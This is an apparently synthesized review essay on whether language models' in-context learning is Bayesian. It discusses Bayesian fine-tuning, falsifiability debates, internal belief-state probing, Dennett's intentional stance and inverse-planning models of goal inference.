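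Taking part in the conversation also changed the models' judgements. In the social setting, models judged whether a Reddit poster was at fault in a conflict, after either receiving the facts passively or advising a simulated poster who revealed the same facts turn by turn. As advisers, they were less inclined to blame the poster, especially early on. This raised their errors when the poster was at fault and lowered them otherwise, so the average error hardly changed for most models. In the medical setting, conversation with an accurate patient lowered the probability of the correct urgency by 5 to 17 percentage points in five of the seven models. The simulated user also reworded the facts, so the wording may account for some of these effects.

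### Training on an ideal reasoner's answers

If models do not combine evidence well by default, further training might teach them to. Qiu and colleagues developed Bayesian teaching, which trains a language model to reproduce the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the resulting models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*.

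In each of the task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's hidden preferences are fixed weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The ideal assistant keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user.

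Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the ideal assistant's recommendations and another on the flights that users preferred. On new users, the first copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model was close to chance (33%). This measure favours the first copy, which was trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations.

When data is limited, a teacher's guesses can be better training data than the right answers. A user's choice in an early round depends on preferences that the assistant has had little chance to infer, so it is a noisy label for the ideal recommendation, which depends only on the evidence available. By the derivation from log loss, the right answers should be enough given unlimited data and perfect training.

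Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear decoders to read the probabilities of different user preferences from each network's internal activity, then used the decoded preferences to calculate the best flight exactly. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, for the copy trained on the ideal recommendations, and by 9 points, to 78%, for the other copy. The second copy had therefore encoded more about the user than its recommendations reflected, much like the models in BayesBench that improved when given their own conclusions.

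A decoder can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity to represent a different preference. The first copy's recommendations then matched the new preference 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The second copy scored 52%, close to chance. The alteration had to cover many tokens and several layers to have any effect, which suggests the network does not store its estimate of the user in one place.

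The benefits of Bayesian teaching carried over to reordered and slightly noisy evidence. Neither reordering the earlier rounds nor replacing one of the user's choices with a random one significantly changed either copy's agreement with the ideal assistant, but three random choices reduced agreement for both. The advantage over training on users' actual choices also appeared in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These tests all used flight recommendations, so they don't show that the training makes a model a better Bayesian on other problems.

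## What would count against the Bayesian account

So far, researchers have explained almost every departure from the Bayesian reference in a way that keeps the model rational. A preference for heads may reflect how people write about coins, and giving less weight to old flips may suit text that often changes subject. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but if researchers can find one for any behaviour, calling a model Bayesian doesn't let us predict what it will do.

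### The objection as an argument

We can set out the objection in three steps:

1. Any coherent predictor that ignores the order of its data makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior.
2. Researchers may choose the prior, the likelihood and the limits on computation after seeing how a model behaves.
3. Therefore, nothing that such a predictor does can refute the claim that it is Bayesian.

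De Finetti's theorem guarantees step 1 for infinite sequences. Because researchers can also choose which computational limits to assume, they can describe even incoherent predictions as the best use of the computation available.

If we can choose any prior, a Bayesian account can closely match even the raw frequency of heads, which has served as the non-Bayesian rival to Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary flip of each kind. Suppose we add a thousandth of a flip of each kind instead. After one head, the prediction is 1.001/1.002, or 0.999, and after seven heads in ten it is 0.700. These predictions are within 0.001 of the raw frequencies, but they are also exactly what a Bayesian would predict if they believed that nearly every coin lands the same way almost every time. Raw frequency is therefore a rival to the Bayesian account only if we have ruled out that prior.

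### The dispute over Bayesian psychology

Psychologists debated this about people before the question arose for transformers. In 2011, Jones and Love criticised what they called "Bayesian fundamentalism", the attempt to explain behaviour from rational principles without studying mental processes. A year later, Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that psychologists could alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that their models were unfalsifiable. They wrote that if the data had been different, researchers would have built another Bayesian model and drawn the same conclusion. They also complained that researchers rarely compared Bayesian models with simpler, non-Bayesian ones that predict much the same behaviour.

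Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the complaint confuses models with frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions about a task, so experiments can refute it. A framework, such as Bayesian inference or evolution by natural selection, is a set of tools for building models, and scientists keep it as long as the models are useful. The case for a framework weakens when its models continually need ad hoc repairs and rarely make correct new predictions.

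They also argued that other approaches are just as flexible, though their flexibility is less explicit. Neural-network models of reading, for example, often set a word's resting activation in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency because that fits the data. A Bayesian model of reading uses word frequency because it estimates how probable each word is.

In their view, comparing people with an ideal is meant to explain why people behave as they do, and seldom to prove that they are optimal. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that it is not always clear what such an explanation adds to the claim that performance is near optimal.

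The distinction between models and frameworks is sound, but if no single result can refute the Bayesian framework, a close match between a model's predictions and a transformer's behavior doesn't establish the framework either. The match supports one model, with its stated prior, likelihood and limits. "In-context learning is Bayesian" is a claim about the framework unless the researcher specifies all three.

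### How far the objection applies to transformers

When researchers control a network's training data, they can't choose the prior afterwards to fit its behavior. Feder and Urbanke, for example, fixed the distribution of biases before training, so a network that followed raw frequencies would have counted against the Bayesian account. Such failures do happen. Dalal and colleagues' network fell far short of the ideal on rules of the form y = ax + b.

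Psychologists can sometimes derive ideal answers from measurements of the world. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of everyday predictions that did this by measuring how the relevant quantities are distributed, but its researchers could not control what their participants had experienced.

Even with a free choice of prior, step 1 covers only a small share of possible predictors. A predictor of ten coin flips must give a probability of heads after each of the 1,023 possible sequences of zero to nine flips, and it could set all of these independently. If the order of flips can't matter, the probabilities of getting 0 through 10 heads determine all of these predictions. Those eleven probabilities must add up to one, so only ten are free. A predictor picked at random would almost certainly be inconsistent with every prior over a fixed bias.

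The effect of order on a model's predictions also sets a minimum on how far the model diverges from any posterior predictive that ignores order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared total variation distance between a model's predictions for two randomly chosen orders is at most twice its average KL divergence, in nats, from a reference that ignores order. The proof assumes nothing else about the reference, so the bound holds for every prior. The earlier model predicts heads with probability 0.60 after half the orders and 0.72 after the rest. Two random orders give different predictions half the time, so the average squared distance is 0.0072. The model must therefore diverge by at least 0.0036 nats on average, or about 0.005 bits, from every order-invariant posterior predictive. This minimum is tiny, but a large effect of order would rule out a close match under any prior.

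It would also count against the Bayesian account if a strong non-Bayesian model fitted transformers' predictions better. Raw frequency is a weak alternative because it gives zero probability to anything that hasn't yet appeared. In Chlon and colleagues' four-symbol task, it did so for 75% of the prompts with 16 examples. A count of coin flips that gives older flips less weight is a stronger alternative. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, it fitted language models' predictions better than Bayesian updating that assumes a fixed bias did.

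A defender can answer that the models are doing Bayesian inference for a coin whose bias changes over time, which changes the likelihood instead of the prior. But if any likelihood is allowed, every predictor is trivially Bayesian, because it can be described as having a prior that puts all its weight on its own forecasts. The defender's answer therefore needs independent support, and the fitted discounts provide little. They correspond to memories of about 1.4 to 11 flips, depending on the model. If models discount old evidence because text changes subject, one model's training text would have to change subject nearly eight times as often as another's. A difference that large seems unlikely, even though the models' training data and later tuning do differ.

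Finally, a fitted model can make predictions about results that were not used to fit it. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula on held-out conditions, and its prediction about how crossover times grow with the number of tasks could have failed. Griffiths and colleagues think a productive framework should make predictions of this kind.

### Where the objection still holds

The objection is much stronger against accounts of models trained on web text, because nobody knows the prior over latent tasks. Researchers can check an explanation based on number frequency by counting how often people write "30" and "29", but nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text. So when a model ignores flipped labels, a researcher can always suppose that flipped rules were rare enough in training.

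If two networks trained on the same data give clearly different predictions for the same prompt, as Google's PaLM models did, they can't both match the Bayesian ideal, whatever the prior was. This test requires that the prompt had a positive probability in training, and it doesn't show which network departs from the ideal.

Adding constraints to a rational analysis can also make a departure from the Bayesian optimum count as optimal. Wurgaft and colleagues increased the assumed complexity of copying fivefold to fit some of their classification results, which is the kind of repair Griffiths and colleagues warn about. It would be better to measure separately how long a network takes to learn to copy when memorising is impossible, and to set the complexity penalty from that. Schubert and colleagues' argument that asymmetric updating is rational would be stronger if the asymmetry disappeared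 in tasks where it reduces winnings.

Support for the Bayesian account also depends on which tasks and candidate predictors researchers choose. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* describes task selection and model selection as closely related problems for Bayesian psychology, and both also arise for neural networks. Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks whose ideal solutions they could calculate, and for most of these an ideal predictor needs only a few running totals. Success on such tasks may not carry over to tasks whose ideal solutions are harder to compute.

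A network can be closer to one candidate model than to another without being close to either, as Aswadi and colleagues found for regression on new tasks. A comparison is therefore more informative if it includes non-Bayesian models and reports how far the network is from the best candidate as well as how the candidates rank.

### Outputs, states and updates

The objection concerns behaviour, but the Bayesian account is sometimes a claim about what happens inside a network. Three claims are easy to confuse:

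- **Output claim:** the network's predictions match a posterior predictive.
- **State claim:** in addition, the network's internal activity carries the posterior, so that someone could read the posterior from it.
- **Updating claim:** in addition, the network makes its predictions by updating that posterior as new data arrive.

Three machines could all follow Laplace's rule for a coin but work differently. The first stores only a table that gives a prediction for every possible sequence. It satisfies only the output claim, because a prediction of 1/2 could come from no flips or from 50 heads in 100, which give very different posteriors. The second also keeps a list of all the flips. Anyone could calculate the posterior from that list, but the machine still looks up its prediction in the table. The third keeps a tally of heads and tails, updates it after each flip, and calculates its prediction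 from it. Only the third machine satisfies the updating claim, but no test of predictions can distinguish it from the other two.

Griffiths and colleagues likewise say that a match between a person's behavior and an optimal solution doesn't show that the person computes that solution, which would often be impossible for realistic problems. They also think an algorithm can approximate Bayesian inference without any Bayesian components. In one model they cite, a person stores past examples and recalls those most similar to the present case. The stored examples act like samples from a prior and the similarity acts like a likelihood, although the algorithm has no explicit prior or likelihood.

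Philosophers have debated how literally to take Bayesian models of the mind. Colombo and Seriès argued in 2012 that Bayesian models of perception were useful for predicting and organising observations but did not yet describe mechanisms in the brain. Michael Rescorla, a realist about these models, argues that their success is a reason to think the perceptual system really has states corresponding to priors and posteriors. Zednik and Jäkel (2016) see the Bayesian model as the start of a research strategy, in which scientists use the ideal solution to form hypotheses about algorithms and mechanisms and then test them.

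For transformers, Colombo and Seriès's position would mean accepting the output claim where evidence supports it, and accepting more only with evidence from inside the network. That evidence is easier to get for transformers than for brains, because researchers can record and change any activation in a network. The output claim can still be informative without the other two claims. Agarwal and colleagues state that their claim of exact Bayesian inference concerns the function from inputs to outputs.

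The updating claim also needs some care for transformers, because a transformer could satisfy the state claim at every position without updating as the tally machine does. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, has to carry its state from one item to the next. A transformer can look back at every earlier item, so it could count the heads afresh at each position and never use the posterior it computed one flip before.

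### Belief states inside trained networks

Mikulik and colleagues' agents were LSTMs, so their results support claims about meta-training in general more directly than claims about transformers. The agents' behaviour closely matched the ideal, which is good evidence for the output claim on those tasks.

For the internal comparison, the researchers gave both agents the same data and trained a small neural network to translate the LSTM's state into the ideal agent's state. This worked well, which supports the state claim. They also translated the ideal agent's state into an LSTM state and computed the LSTM's output from it, but the output was often inaccurate. They suspect that the LSTM keeps distinctions that the ideal agent drops, such as the order of past flips, in which case no translation could recover the right LSTM state from the posterior alone. This result shows that the LSTM's state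 contains more than the posterior, but it doesn't refute the state claim, since the LSTM may carry the posterior along with unnecessary detail.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for posteriors in transformers. They trained each network on sequences from one hidden Markov model. An ideal predictor of such a sequence keeps a belief state, which is a posterior over the model's hidden states. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after the token x it becomes

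    η' = η T(x) / [sum of the entries of η T(x)]

The entry of the matrix T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, produces x and moves to state j.

One example is a sequence that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts with no idea of the position in the pattern can be certain, after seeing 0, 1, that the next digit is the random one. After 1, 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both cases give each digit a probability of 1/2, but the belief states differ. If the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose information it needs one step later.

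In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states and three tokens, and the ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the 64 activations in the network's final layer to the probabilities of the three hidden states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, which appeared gradually during training and remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the pattern from arbitrary activity.

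A second process generates two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. No single layer represented these states well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely followed distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The first figure is high partly because the decoder was fitted to the true beliefs. The more important finding is that a linear decoder could separate beliefs with identical next-token predictions.

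These results support the state claim for small transformers, but each network was trained on a single process. Its belief states are therefore about the current state of that process, rather than which of many latent tasks generated the prompt. Shai and colleagues expect the same to hold for in-context learning but did not test it. Agarwal and colleagues varied the process from one sequence to the next and found that activity in Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. However, such clusters can show which state is most probable without showing the whole posterior.

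### Why decoding does not show use

A decoder can show that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it. In the earlier example, the list of flips contains the posterior, although the machine never uses the list. Mikulik and colleagues found that, on the bandit tasks, the states of untrained LSTMs often matched the ideal states about as well as those of trained ones. They suspect that a large random network maps each history to a different state, so its activity records the inputs and the decoder does the inference.

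Shai and colleagues' evidence is less open to this explanation, because their decoder was linear and its accuracy improved with training. But they say they did not directly test whether the network uses its belief states for Bayesian updating. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so good predictions don't require a linear code.

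To show that the network uses a decoded state, researchers have to change that state and check whether the predictions change. Chlon and colleagues' patching experiment did this for the running tally of coin flips, and Tsvilodub and colleagues did it for a user's preferences. Both experiments show that the decoded information affects predictions, but not that the network computes each new posterior from the previous one.

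Researchers could test that with the pattern 0, 1, R by giving the network 0, 1 and replacing the part of its activity that encodes the belief state with the corresponding part from 1, 0. The next prediction should stay at 1/2. If the next digit is 0, the network should then predict 1 if it updates the replaced belief, and 0 if it works from the original digits. The researchers must replace only the decoded part, because copying all the activity would amount to giving the network a different prompt. A negative result would be ambiguous unless they stopped later positions from attending to the original digits.

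In the table, the output claim assumes a stated prior and likelihood unless the entry says otherwise.

| Possible observation | What it would refute |
|---|---|
| A network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases predicts heads with near certainty after one head | The output claim |
| Predictions for coin flips change substantially with the order of the flips | The output claim, for every prior over a fixed bias |
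| Two networks with the same training data give clearly different predictions for a prompt that could occur in training | The output claim for at least one network, whatever the prior |
| A fitted formula fails on new conditions and needs another constant | That particular model, but not the Bayesian framework |
| Activity is identical throughout the network after two prompts with different posteriors | The state claim |
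| A decoder works equally well on an untrained network | None of the three claims, but decoding would no longer support the state claim |
| Changing the decoded posterior has no effect on any later prediction, even when the network cannot look back at the earlier data | The updating claim, for the decoded state |

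## The rationality assumption in the intentional stance

The state and updating claims concern what happens inside a network, whereas Dennett's account of belief starts from behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict, across a wide range, by assuming that it is rational. The account therefore depends on what "rational" means and on why the assumption should hold for any real system.

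### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced the intentional stance with the example of a chess-playing computer. Its opponent could try to predict the next move from the physical stance, by using the laws of physics to trace energy through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent would work through the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as intended. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the circuits and the program, works out which move would be best given the position, the rules and the aim of winning, and predicts that the computer will make that move.

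Predictions of a chess computer's moves from the design stance fail if the machine breaks down. Predictions from the intentional stance fail then too, and also when a working machine plays badly, but they need far less information. They often don't single out one move, but they do narrow the options. Dennett points out that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

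### What a system ought to believe and want

The procedure in *True Believers* has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett suggests ascribing belief in all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A mouse that sees a cat at the left-hand hole and cheese at the right-hand one believes that they are there, but it probably has no belief about the colour of the skirting board. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie, and that explanation usually relies on true beliefs. For example, someone who falsely believes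 what Jones told them may have the true beliefs that Jones said it and that Jones is usually honest.

The interpreter starts with basic desires, including those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then adds desires for whatever the system believes is the best means to those ends. The mouse wants to eat and to avoid danger, so it should go right.

No single action shows what someone believes. To infer from a man's standing under a tree that he believes it is raining, we need to know that he wants to stay dry, and to infer that he wants to stay dry, we need to know that he believes it is raining. Dennett thinks we can still work out both because people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

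### What "rational" requires

In the 1971 paper, a move is rational if it is the best one given certain goals, constraints and information, even if the information is wrong. A chess computer with a faulty record of the board could therefore make a rational move that loses its queen.

The interpreter also has to assume that the system reasons logically to some extent. Suppose the mouse believes that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. Unless we can assume that the mouse will combine these beliefs, we can't use them to predict which way it will go. An ideally rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, but Dennett accepts that no actual system does. In *True Believers*, he recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as needed. The system only has to be rational enough to reach the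 conclusions that matter to what it is doing.

Dennett resists building a fixed allowance for error into the concept of belief. Suppose that a group of weak chess players make three illegal moves per game on average, without noticing. They are still playing chess and sometimes breaking its rules, rather than playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. In the same way, he argues, people who fail to draw a conclusion are falling short of a norm, not following a more lenient one.

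In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett says he uses "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking. He doesn't define it as logical consistency or obedience to decision theory, since we might discover that a method we now approve of is a bad one. This protects his account from counterexamples that assume a particular formal theory, but it also makes the rationality assumption less definite. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), Stich (2011) asks whether a frog, when a fly passes, ought to believe that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty. He doubts that we know what such a question means, let alone how to answer it.

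### Believers who reason badly

Stich's main objection is that people often reason badly and still have beliefs. For example, an astronaut might send a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid that he can see through the window. We would explain the accident by saying that he knew about the asteroid but failed to use that knowledge. An ideally rational agent could not fail in this way, so Stich argues that if we replaced our ordinary notion of belief with Dennett's, we would have to give up such explanations, and psychologists who study errors in reasoning would have to give up their hypotheses. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich remarks that much of what those psychologists have found would appal Aristotle, who thought of man as the rational animal.

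Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. In one, the "hard line", Dennett keeps the ideal and holds that descriptions in terms of belief fail when people are irrational, so we have to switch to the design stance. That may be right for severe mental illness, but it is implausible for a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. Our first guess is that he is not yet good at sums, not that he wants to cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

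On the "soft line", we can use theories of imperfect agents with particular limits on memory or inference, and we test which theory best predicts a given person's behavior. Stich prefers this line but thinks it still gives the ideal of rationality too large a role. He thinks we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves. We can easily describe mistakes that we could imagine making, but we struggle to describe reasoning that is very unlike ours.

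In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett discusses a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. When the customer points out the error, we expect the boy to be surprised and to hand over the two cents, because we think he believed he had given the right change and wants to be fair. Most of our interpretation therefore still treats him as rational, but there may be no answer to the question of exactly which false belief about numbers led him to the wrong amount.

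This is a good reply to the objection that a single mistake makes talk of beliefs incoherent. It helps less with prediction, because we could not have predicted from the boy's beliefs and desires that he would be two cents short. We would also need to know something about how children do subtraction. Dennett accepts that people use many such generalisations, but he regards them as additions to a framework that assumes rationality.

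Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) argues that to have beliefs, an agent must make some of the sound inferences that are appropriate to its beliefs and desires, but need not make all of them. Cherniak's main reason is that finite agents cannot be perfectly rational. For example, a truth table for 100 independent statements, which lists every combination of true and false, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. A computer that checked a billion rows per second would need 40 trillion years to test the statements for consistency this way.

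Two of Stich's characters show where the minimum might lie. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop a dangerous operation. His data logically implied the danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes, but when he sees the light, it "just never occurred to him" to give the order. Otto's failure makes us wonder whether he really knew the instruction, whereas Oscar's gives us no reason to doubt his beliefs. Minimal rationality can explain this difference if it requires the easy and urgent inferences. But "some, not all" doesn't specify which inferences those are, and the answer presumably depends on facts about human minds that an interpreter can't work out from the ideal of rationality alone.

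### Natural selection as the warrant

It is reasonable to assume that a chess computer is rational because its programmers worked hard to make it play well. For living things, Dennett justifies the assumption by appealing to natural selection. He imagines finding creatures on another planet that move about, multiply and react to events. If they evolved, they should respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. An observer who has identified the dangers and resources around them can then work out which goals and information would be useful to them, and predict their behaviour.

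Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat any similar food as poisonous, even if nearly all of it is safe.

The example is weaker than it looks, because an animal can avoid a food without believing that it is poisonous. Suppose 5% of similar foods are poisonous, and a safe meal is worth 1 unit and a poisonous one −100. Eating then has an expected value of 0.95 − 5, or about −4, so an animal with accurate beliefs would also refuse the food. Stich's other point is harder to answer. A rule of thumb can give the right results in the environment where it evolved and still be invalid, so evolution can favour reasoning that violates logic or probability theory. Dennett could define rational reasoning as whatever selection favours, but then an interpreter could no longer rely on logic and decision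 theory to predict what the animal will do. The interpreter would have to study the animal's body, history and surroundings in detail, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

Dennett defended the assumption more fully in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983). Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had criticised biologists for assuming that every trait is an optimal adaptation, an attitude they compared to that of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thought everything was for the best. Dennett argued that the intentional stance makes the same kind of assumption and that both are legitimate research strategies. A biologist who assumes that a trait is optimal can calculate what it should be like. If the actual trait differs, the biologist looks for a constraint or a function that the calculation left out.

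Dennett applied this to vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls when they see a leopard. A monkey that calls because it wants others to know about the leopard should have no reason to call when it is alone, whereas a monkey that calls only by reflex should call anyway. Assuming the monkey is rational therefore suggests an observation that could distinguish the two explanations, even if the assumption later turns out to be wrong.

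This is a convincing defence of a method for finding hypotheses, but it doesn't show that organisms are optimal. An investigator who always responds to failure by adding a constraint never tests whether they are. The last of Anderson's six steps has the same problem.

### What success shows

The intentional stance can also succeed for trivial reasons. In Dennett's example, we could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

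The intentional stance adds a great deal to a physical account of people. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They calculate the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't notice that countless other finger movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

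Dennett makes this more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list of the details. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter once the corrections are included.

Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves, so recording which one they chose takes 5 bits. An observer using the intentional stance assigns 90% of the probability to six sensible moves, split equally among them, and the player chooses one of the six 90% of the time. Using the observer's predictions, recording a move takes about 3.3 bits on average. The shorter record is evidence of a pattern, even though the observer can't predict any single move with certainty and is badly wrong about one move in ten.

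On this view, two interpretations can both capture real patterns, and sometimes neither is better. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers (1979)*, written before Dennett's paper was published, similarly holds that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition for every possible case needlessly destroys them.

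Predictive success is also weak evidence about mechanism. Dennett separated the claim that behaviour shows this pattern, which he considered beyond doubt for people, from the claim that the brain contains a matching pattern of inner states, one for each belief. He thought some version of the second claim would probably prove correct, but considered it a hypothesis for scientists to test.

### Inferring goals by inverse planning

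Dennett left the procedure informal. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave a mathematical version of part of it, as a model of how people infer the goals of someone they are watching. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning goes from actions back to the goal. The model assumes that better actions are more probable:

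    P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

Here s is the situation, g is the goal, and Q(s, a, g) is the expected value of taking action a and then acting well. The sum runs over all available actions a′. The noise parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

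An observer then applies Bayes' rule to the possible goals, with these probabilities as the likelihood of each observed action.

Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with a coffee machine some way to the left and a printer some way to the right, and each step costs her one unit. A step away from her goal puts her two steps further from it than a step towards it would have, so the two actions differ in value by 2. If both goals are equally probable at first, the model gives these results:

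| Noise parameter β | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a step towards the goal | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Odds that she wants coffee, after two steps left | 1 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 2,981 to 1 |

The more rational the observer takes her to be, the more each step reveals about her goal. But an observer who assumed perfect rationality could not explain three steps left and one right, because that sequence would be impossible under either goal. With any finite β, the step right cancels one of the steps left, and the odds are the same as after two steps left. The formula thus treats the highest-value action as the ideal and uses a separate parameter, β, to represent how far behaviour strays from it, which is close to Stich's soft line.

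The 2009 model assumes that the agent knows its surroundings. Later versions also infer beliefs, by assigning a prior probability to each combination of belief and desire. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the woman has the two machines the wrong way round. If she heads left and acts on her beliefs without error, there is a 90% probability that she wants coffee and a 10% probability that she wants the printer and is mistaken about where it is. As in Dennett's procedure, a false belief remains possible, but attributing one requires more evidence.

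The noise in this model is random and makes serious errors rarer than minor ones, so the model suits occasional slips better than systematic mistakes, such as those of a child who always subtracts the wrong way. The model also has to rule out some interpretations from the start. An agent that wanted the opposite of what the woman wants, and always preferred the actions that served its aims worst, would take the same steps. Watching her walk could never rule out such an agent, so only the requirement that β is not negative excludes it.

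### Weighing an agent against a device

Inverse planning asks which goal an agent has and takes for granted that it is watching an agent. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg removed this assumption in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device responds to its inputs according to some fixed mechanism, while an agent chooses actions to achieve a goal. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

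    odds of agent = prior odds × P(actions | agent) / P(actions | device)

The probability for the agent is an average over possible goals, and the probability for the device is an average over possible mechanisms. An explanation that could fit almost any outcome gains little support from fitting the one that occurred, as with the arbitrary mappings in Dalal and colleagues' experiments.

In the corridor example with β = 1, the rival explanation is a machine that steps left with a fixed but unknown probability. If the two explanations are equally likely at first, eight steps left favour the agent by only 1.6 to 1, because a machine biased to the left would also keep going left. Someone then swaps the coffee machine and the printer, and the next eight steps all go right. An agent that wants coffee should do this, whereas the simple machine would have to produce eight steps each way in exactly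 this order by chance, so the odds in favour of the agent rise to about 14,000 to 1.

The result depends on which devices the comparison includes. A machine that always steps towards the smell of coffee would also have turned round, and it would have taken the same 16 steps with certainty. If this machine had a prior probability above about 7% among the devices, the comparison would favour the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues therefore call their definition of agency relative.

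## Where the two rationality assumptions agree and where they part

Take a prompt with three false sums and one unfinished sum:

    2+2=5
    3+1=5
    4+4=9
    5+2=

A predictor that infers the rule of adding one to every sum answers 8, while an agent that wants to state the true sum answers 7. Both answers are rational, so assuming that the model is rational isn't enough to predict its answer.

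Rational analysis and the intentional stance both predict behaviour by working out what would be best, without tracing the mechanism, and both need a reason to expect the system to do what is best. For a chess computer they give the same prediction, because winning is both the goal its programmers built in and the desire an opponent would ascribe to it. For a language model they can disagree, because pretraining rewards predicting the next token, while someone who types a sum usually wants the total.

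| | Rational analysis of a pretrained model | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|
| What is optimal | A probability for every possible next token | An action |
| Which goal | Low log loss, which engineers chose | The system's own desires |
| Where the content comes from | The source of the training data, if known | The interpreter, who works out what the system ought to believe and want |
| What failure means | The analyst revises the assumed environment or limits | The interpreter finds a special explanation or moves to the design stance |
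| Who is rational | The predictor that training produced | Whoever the interpreter treats as the agent, which may be a character in the text |

Taking the intentional stance towards a system involves assuming that it is rational and using that assumption to predict its behaviour, as well as describing it in mental terms. Most studies of whether people take the stance towards robots ask them to choose between mentalistic and non-mentalistic descriptions. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects that this captures only one aspect of the stance, the attribution of mental states. Someone can say that a model "thinks" the answer is 8 without predicting anything from the assumption that the model is rational.

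### Why a good predictor answers 8

Suppose one in 10,000 people who write lists of sums adds one to every answer. These writers give the raised answer 99% of the time, while ordinary writers make that mistake in 1% of sums. Each line of the prompt multiplies the odds of the off-by-one rule by 99. After two lines, the two kinds of writer are about equally likely. After three, the odds are 97 to 1 in favour of the rule, and the posterior predictive probability of the raised answer, 8, is 98%.

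The three lines are evidence about the writer, not about arithmetic, so an agent that wants to state the true sum has no reason to change its answer because of them.

The ideal predictor also outputs probabilities rather than a single answer. After only two lines, it would give 7 and 8 about the same probability, so a program that sampled from its predictions would write each about half the time. An agent that wanted to state the true sum would always write 7.

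In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on this task. All six learned the rule, and more examples always helped. On single-digit sums, Gemma 2 9B followed the rule 33% of the time with four examples and 86% with 16, so it might well answer 7 after only three examples.

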